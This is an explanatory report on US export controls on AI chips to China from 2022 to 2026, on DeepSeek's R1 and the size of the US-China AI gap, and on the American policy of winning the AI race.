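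The 2023 revision dropped the connection test and added one that divides a chip's score by its area, so that buyers could not get round the limit with many small chips. It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The bureau had told critics that six months' notice of the first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But that rule still allowed sales of the A800 and H800, which gave those buyers most of a year to stockpile chips.

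Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score was about half the threshold and just below 2,400, a lower limit at which some chips also needed a licence. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which makes it good at generating answers for users, because a chip doing this spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. The bureau's score did not include memory speed. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the new rules also aimed at "impairing" China's development of its own semiconductor industry, a much broader goal than keeping particular chips away from the Chinese military.

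### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

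By then the new administration had stopped sales of the H20 to China. It allowed them again in July in return for 15% of the revenue (Alleyne, 2025, *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China*). Beijing then objected on security grounds and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. A few weeks later Trump said nobody outside the United States should have Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time. Both remarks appear in Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*.

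On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so its processing performance is more than three times the 2023 export threshold and nearly seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had banned in the spring.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now review applications case by case, rather than presume denial, for chips that scored below 21,000 and whose memory speed was also under a set limit. The seller had to show that the exports would not delay supply to American customers, and could send China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent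 American laboratory had to test at least a sample of every shipment.

The new policy applied only to chips shipped from the United States, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Routing the chips through the United States allowed for the testing and let the government collect its share. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the 25% was a tariff on chips entering the country on their way to China. The government probably used an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

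Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The H200 would have been a leading chip in 2023, but it was also now a generation behind Blackwell chips, which score around 36,000. Unlike the 2022 rule, which set a fixed limit on performance, the January policy let China buy better chips as long as Americans had still better ones.

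Few H200s seem to have reached China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

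Policy reversed in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that American officials were investigating over chips diverted to China. Officials suspected she was a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. These sales had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue.

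The government released a new rule the same week, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. It deals with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad without taking possession of a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Commerce Department had resisted the rule for some time.

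### The rules in force in December 2026

| Transaction | Current position |
|---|---|
| Selling China chips better than the H200, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin | Presumption of denial |
| Selling China the H200 and similar chips from the United States | Case-by-case review, though Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Supplying chips to a data centre anywhere that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP in total | Licence required since 19 November |
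| Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required since 19 November, with an exception for American companies |
| Sending advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, with an exception for approved companies |

The January policy on the H200 appears to remain in force alongside the November rule, which formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American companies train frontier models on clusters more than a hundred times that size. A Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work over several connected sites, because data centres that operate as one pool count together (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Unconnected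 sites would be of little use for training, but the company could still use them to answer users' questions. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt, which should help ByteDance.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If a data centre will not tell a chip supplier who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

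The rule may not survive a challenge in court. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, which suggests that it thought it had none, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Effects on China

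Epoch AI, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that China had about 15% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and the United States about 75%, though its records covered only a fraction of the total. Export controls are only part of the reason for the difference, because American companies also spend far more. But money seems to be a smaller obstacle for Chinese companies than it was. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in a year, to $7.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

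Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that after the November rule everyone in China had "less compute, advanced compute, to work with", and that the next versions of Tencent's models would probably take longer to train. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing power. Executives have an interest in blaming Washington for delays, so the limits companies place on their own customers are better evidence. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July, and in November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free chips for training. Even this evidence is imperfect, since demand for a popular product can exceed what any company's chips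 can serve.

The shortage would be worse if the controls had worked as intended. Industry insiders told the newspaper that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, and people familiar with Megaspeed said it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to reach China. Nobody has a reliable total because smuggled sales go unreported.

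Other chips went to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reports that some of these companies may have bought Blackwells without the licences they needed after the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 the bureau said in guidance that such purchases had required licences since 2023, but it allowed existing data centres to keep running.

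Renting compute overseas has probably mattered more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies are already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. How much the new rule reduces their compute will depend on enforcement, and the department responsible for enforcing the rule did not want it.

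Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips and has become good at connecting very large numbers of them, which partly compensates for weaker individual chips. It planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted and not many more than the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It has installed many of them at one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the United States.

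Chinese chipmakers look stronger by market share. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, with foreign companies' share falling from 34% to 21%. But Huawei would gain share even with mediocre chips when one government bans competing chips and the other discourages their use. DeepSeek's attempt to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei hardware will be a better test of the chips' quality.

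### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead and keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The chip shortage gives this argument solid support, because companies with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

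The military argument for the controls is less straightforward, because limits on data-centre chips do nothing to stop cheap drones like Russia's. The controls make more sense against large models that could plan operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. However, the controls also slow a great deal of ordinary business, because the same chips can run commercial products such as shopping assistants.

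Huang and other critics argue that China is less dangerous as a customer than as a competitor with a chip industry outside American control. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and unfamiliar software. Now they have to, and their orders fund Huawei's next generation of chips while their engineers find faults in the current one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, but China has since made "real progress" on a domestic supply chain. He thinks China's growing confidence explains why Xi, who regularly raised export controls with President Joe Biden, hardly seems to have mentioned them in Washington in September 2026.

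Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. It set up its first big semiconductor fund eight years before the controls, and when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200, Beijing discouraged or held up the purchases even though Chinese developers were short of chips. Supporters think such a government is unlikely to stay dependent on Nvidia just because Nvidia is willing to sell. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says that Beijing intends to "steal the technology or build the technology, or both".

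This reply is strong but does not fully answer the objection. Beijing's refusals came after the 2022 rule had shown how easily Washington could cut off supplies, and Chinese companies, unlike their government, had kept buying Nvidia chips whenever they could. The controls gave those companies a reason to go along with China's policy of self-reliance, though they probably did not create the policy.

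The controls have also made that policy harder to carry out, because Washington restricts chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, and production cannot rise quickly without better machines. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks that losing access to American computing power could bring self-sufficiency forward, but that "it is going to take a while". So far there is better evidence that the controls slow China down than that they speed it up, partly because shortages appear at once and a successful chip industry would take years to become visible.

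### Cold War precedents

The United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, from 1949 to 1994. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, including advanced computers and machine tools, and any member could block an exception. The Soviet Union evaded the limits much as Chinese companies do now. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied it with equipment for shaping submarine propellers, which American officials said made Soviet submarines quieter. The Soviet Union also copied Western designs, basing a family of computers on IBM's System/360, but it never caught up in computing. It still matched the United States in nuclear missiles, which needed far less computing power than a modern AI model.

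CoCom cost its members less because the Soviet bloc bought little from them. China once provided roughly a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and it makes goods that American companies need. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). CoCom's members had to agree on its lists, whereas Washington now writes most of the chip rules itself and applies them to companies in other countries.

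CoCom's members did not need quick results and kept their export limits in place for more than forty years. The case for chip controls depends much more on timing. If a lead of a year or two in AI could bring a decisive advantage, delaying China for that long might be worth facing a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. The case looks much weaker if the gains from AI come slowly, through adoption, because China may have both the applications and the chips by the time those gains arrive.

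## DeepSeek's 2025 model and the size of the American lead

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best model on hard problems in mathematics and programming. The first American controls on AI chips had begun a little over two years earlier. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On 27 January Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Investors feared that if good models needed less computing power, Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

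Some experts had thought China was unlikely to produce such a model. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, had predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier but kept its method secret. DeepSeek published its model and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

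DeepSeek started with V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and trained it further by trial and error. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers and a simple program checked which were right, so nobody had to write out worked solutions. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. Each answer's weight was its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The rarer right answers are, the more weight each one gets.

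During this training, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult American school mathematics competition. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and did better than about 96% of human contestants on the programming site Codeforces. But it correctly answered only 30% of the questions on a test of plain facts. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

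R1 may also have benefited from American models. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it said it had included them unintentionally.

### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm was about cost, but the figure people quoted, $5.576 million, was for V3, not R1. DeepSeek had reported 2.788 million chip-hours of computing and assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour. It used Nvidia's H800, a chip that American rules allowed China to buy until late 2023. With 2,048 chips running at once, the work would have taken about 57 days.

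According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, the company warned that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data collection, R1's additional training and the computing power needed to answer users. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, roughly 25 times as many as it used for the V3 run. Renting that many for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $876 million. However, DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, an investment firm that also used them for trading.

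Developers can use a lot of computing power on experiments before they settle on the final version of a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, describes a test of four values for a single setting. Each value was tested on 256 chips for 36 hours, so the whole test took almost 37,000 chip hours, and developers run many like it.

V3 was still remarkably cheap to train. The programmer Simon Willison compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip hours, about 11 times as many as V3. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million on the same narrow basis. Part of the saving came from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Calculations in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) suggest that a model of this design should need about 2.5 million chip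 hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had therefore used known methods very well, but the usual relation between computing power and results still held. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that only three to five other laboratories had optimised their systems equally well.

### "AI's Sputnik moment"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before Nvidia's shares fell. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the phrase in the Senate and urged both parties to do more together on AI, as he had since 2023. Brown writes in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". The House committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to get round the export controls, and asked whether restricted chips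 were reaching China through Singapore.

As in 1957, people could check what the rival had built but had to guess at what lay behind it.

| | Sputnik, 1957 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could check | The satellite's radio signals and orbit | The model itself, which anyone could download and test |
| What they could not check | How many missiles the Soviet Union had | How many chips DeepSeek had and what it spent on research |
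| What many inferred | The Soviet Union was well ahead in missiles | The best AI no longer needed many chips, and export controls had failed |
| What later evidence showed | It had only a handful of intercontinental missiles | Demand for chips kept growing, and Chinese companies remained short of them |

The inference that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips was wrong, at least over the next two years. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from about $39 billion in the quarter that ended just before its shares crashed to roughly three times that by autumn 2026. Companies used the savings to train larger models and serve more people.

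R1 was also weak evidence that export controls had failed. DeepSeek's success with the H800 showed a gap in the rules more than the effect of denying a Chinese company good chips. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that the restrictions helped DeepSeek by forcing it to become efficient. Scarcity probably encouraged some of the engineering, but every company gains from cheaper training, and DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

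The comparison with Sputnik also fails because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while R1 nearly matched a model that OpenAI had already released. R1 was good evidence that China could follow closely, but people who concluded that China was about to overtake the United States went well beyond that evidence.

### How the two countries talked about DeepSeek

In 2026 Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder published a study of what people said about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compared American government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Their summary for Tech Policy Press, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), concentrates on national sovereignty, the scale of computing, and openness.

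The four groups drew different conclusions from the same Nvidia chip. American officials mostly saw restricting it as a way to limit China's progress, and they took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls had gaps and should be tightened. Xinhuanet said the success had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold China back. Reddit users were mostly interested in Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers who were proud of DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, the software programmers use to run Nvidia's chips.

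Liu and Widder argue that governments cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, and then cite the results as proof that they are in one. American officials, for example, used DeepSeek's success with the H800, a weakened chip, to argue for more controls. They made a similar argument for data centres. R1 seemed to show that a company could get good results with much less computing power, but neither the American nor the Chinese government gave up on scale, and American officials said the answer was to build faster.

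The study is good evidence of how officials fitted DeepSeek into existing policies, but weaker evidence of public opinion, since people who discuss AI models on Reddit and Zhihu are more interested in technology than most. Liu and Widder also conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question, but studying how people talk cannot settle that. Officials can exaggerate a race whether the two countries' models are close or far apart, so the gap between the models has to be measured.

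### A few per cent or several months

The best-known comparison is in Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". The comparison uses scores from Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, which was 39 points (2.7%) higher than the 1,464 scored by the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

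The percentage means very little because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction about who would win, but it would reduce the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. It is more useful to convert the 39 points into a win rate. Under the usual chess formula, the higher-rated model wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, so users would prefer the American model a little more often than not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With that gap, GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of the time.

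The 39-point gap can also be expressed as a delay. In February 2025 the best American model had 1,405 points, and R1 was 5 points behind. Over the next 13 months the best American score rose by 98 points, or about 7.5 a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap is a delay of roughly five months. If progress slowed to 3 points a month, the same gap would be a delay of 13 months, even though users would notice no more difference between the two models than before.

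Arena has weaknesses too. It measures which answers people prefer, and those may not be correct. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can raise their scores by testing several versions of a model and adapting to the site. A vote on a short answer is also weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long task.

### Government tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, made up of tasks with right and wrong answers, and estimated each model's ability from which problems it solved. V4 Pro's estimated ability was about the same as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek itself had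 placed V4 Pro roughly level with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a test of fixing real software bugs, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. But on a private test of cybersecurity skills, V4 Pro scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. These figures come from a Russian account of the evaluation on the site Takoe Kino. The site also reports a complaint that outsiders cannot reproduce the results because CAISI keeps two of the nine tests private, and that the gap was widest on those two.

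The complaint is fair, but private tests have the advantage that developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. A model that does well on public tests and badly on private ones may have been trained on the public questions. The science questions also leave little room for a better model to score higher, since the leading models already score about 90%.

CAISI is not neutral. According to NIST, its job includes assessing the state of international competition, as President Trump's AI plan directs, and helping to secure American leadership. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found a widening gap, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one.

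The British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap was shrinking. It estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in summer 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The open models it looked at included V4 Pro, so two governments' testers disagreed somewhat about the same model.

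### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 and set off a smaller version of the DeepSeek panic. Moonshot said K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the world's largest open-weight model (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Within a day it became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

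Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thought K3's coding matched that of the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which would put it about four to six months behind. Other analysts described the gap as a matter of weeks, Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

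K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks. The British institute and CAISI tested it together within a week of its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. This matters more than a web design ranking if the fear is that AI will cripple another country's defences.

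American companies often attribute Chinese progress to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results were too good for distillation alone to explain. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credited a talented team and strong research, and added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. American officials restricted such rentals in November.

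David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed American politicians, who he said were blocking data centres, adding state regulations and pushing for official approval of the most advanced models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). But Moonshot had fewer chips than its American rivals, so a shortage of American data centres does not explain why its model was good. Investors again wondered whether American companies were spending too much, but analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising, according to Howard Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026).

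### Trump's estimate

On 26 September 2026, at the end of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His estimate is well above the other estimates from 2026.

| Basis of the estimate | Date | Chinese model | American lead |
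|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Arena, at the recent pace of progress | March | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | About 5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| British AI Security Institute | July | Leading open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Dean Ball's view of coding ability | July | Kimi K3 | About 4 to 6 months |
| Trump's remark | September | None named | 12 to 18 months |

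Trump did not say what he was measuring. The lead may well be longer in some fields, such as cyberattacks, and public tests leave out models that companies have not released. American companies have also released better models since the summer. But nobody has published evidence of a general lead of a year or more. Trump also had a reason to choose a high number, since he was explaining why he would not share American technology with China.

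Sacks and Trump both argued against slowing American AI development, Sacks in July out of fear of losing and Trump in September because the United States had a large lead. The size of the gap evidently did not decide the policy. Similarly, Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington in late 2026 wanted a bigger lead over China before they would accept slower development, but none of them could say how big. Qian adds that Chinese models have consistently been months behind in evaluations, while Americans have continued to describe China as catching up or even winning.

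### Compute, quality and adoption

The United States and China rank differently depending on what one counts.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in large AI clusters, 2025 estimate | About 75% | About 15% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Best score on Arena, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Share of the world's new industrial robots, 2024 | About 6% | 54% |

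The investment figures, from CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese state funds. Even so, the United States leads by far more in money and chips than in models. One reason is that a follower needs less computing power than a leader, because it can read about the experiments that worked, or study the leader's products, instead of running the experiments that failed. Each new improvement also tends to take much more computing power than the last, so five times as many chips do not make a model five times as good.

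Those chips still matter after training. Moonshot built K3, a model close to the frontier, but suspended new subscriptions, which suggests that it had trouble supplying the model to everyone who wanted it.

China leads in using robots, but its factories bought most of them for jobs such as welding and lifting, which do not need a frontier model. China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web (2026), yet American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

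It is just as easy to overestimate America's loss of talent. The movement of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, The Next Web reports, but most of those who came earlier have stayed. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian.

For businesses choosing a model, price can matter more than a few months' difference in quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. K3's price advantage was smaller, partly because it writes so much before it finishes a task. It cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can download K3, but running it takes equipment worth millions or tens of millions of yen (roughly tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars), according to UDN's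 *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. Most users will therefore rent it from a company that has enough chips.

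## The American policy of winning the AI race

In March 2021 a commission that Congress had created to study AI and national security advised the United States to win the race for AI supremacy, but wrote that this race "is not like the space race to the moon". By July 2025 winning had become presidential policy. That month the White House published its main plan for AI, and several of Trump's top officials wrote in the introduction that the United States and its allies had to win the race "just like we won the space race".

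### Two commissions

The 2021 remark comes from the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The *Final Report* says even electricity is too small a comparison for AI, though it borrows Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". It describes the prize loosely, as "enormous power for the companies and countries that harness" AI, with significant advantages for whoever moves first. It also warns that China could take the lead within a decade.

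In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, explain the cost by comparison with the Interstate Highway System, to which Eisenhower and a Democratic Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 money. They called their own request of $40 billion for AI research a modest down payment and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. The comparison suited a report that was largely about getting the government to adopt AI, because the benefits of a road network come from using it rather than from beating a rival. Schmidt and Work still wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, even if it should "race together with partners" on work such as discovering vaccines.

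The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and the Biden administration's export controls followed in 2022. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission who had moved to the White House, was one of the people behind those controls, according to Transformer.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Under their proposal, the government would give AI companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The commissioners wrote that whichever country led in key technologies, including AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, would "tip the balance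 of power in its favor".

The commissioners offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. In their key findings on AI, they put the United States ahead in chips, computing power and models, and mentioned no Chinese AGI programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed a new Manhattan Project for AGI, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to warn them. That is a reasonable case for preparing, but it would justify a race whatever China was doing. The original Manhattan Project had the same weakness. Its scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and the Allies learned only late in the war that the German programme had never come close.

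Congress has not set up the programme. Trump's advisers took up the idea of winning, but without making AGI the finish line.

### What the Action Plan does

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, titled "Winning the Race", describes a contest for "global dominance" in AI. The officials who introduced it wrote that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", as The Hill reports. David Sacks said the United States had to win "to remain the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). This prize is much smaller than the one Johnson or Putin described, because winning it mostly means keeping a position the country already has. A country with the second-largest ecosystem would get many of the same benefits.

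America's AI Action Plan lists more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten, but its goals are not binding. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes speed as the plan's main emphasis. Most of the actions fall into four areas.

The first part of the plan is deregulation. On his first day back in office, Trump had already revoked a Biden order that required developers to report safety information to the government. The plan tells agencies to remove rules that slow AI development and to drop references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risks. In 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Congress had not passed the proposal by July.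 The race is a weak argument for deregulation, because Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier even though they need a licence before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

The case for data centres and energy is stronger. Officials noted that American generating capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly expanded its grid. They promised quicker permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and a larger workforce to build them. Nearby residents have objected to the demand for electricity and its effect on their bills. Trump answered in September 2026 that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

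The government also wants other countries to use American AI. The Commerce and State Departments are to help industry sell AI chips, models and software to allies. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Sacks had already cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. American officials have also used the race to justify refusing chips to China. These positions are consistent if the aim is to have the most customers, but they show that officials can use the race to justify many different policies.

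The plan also covers military adoption, including secure data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies and a push to get the Defense Department to use more AI. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further and ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems. He said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as an example of how racing reduces caution. The plan is more careful, calling for research on how to understand and control AI systems and for tests of whether frontier models threaten national security.

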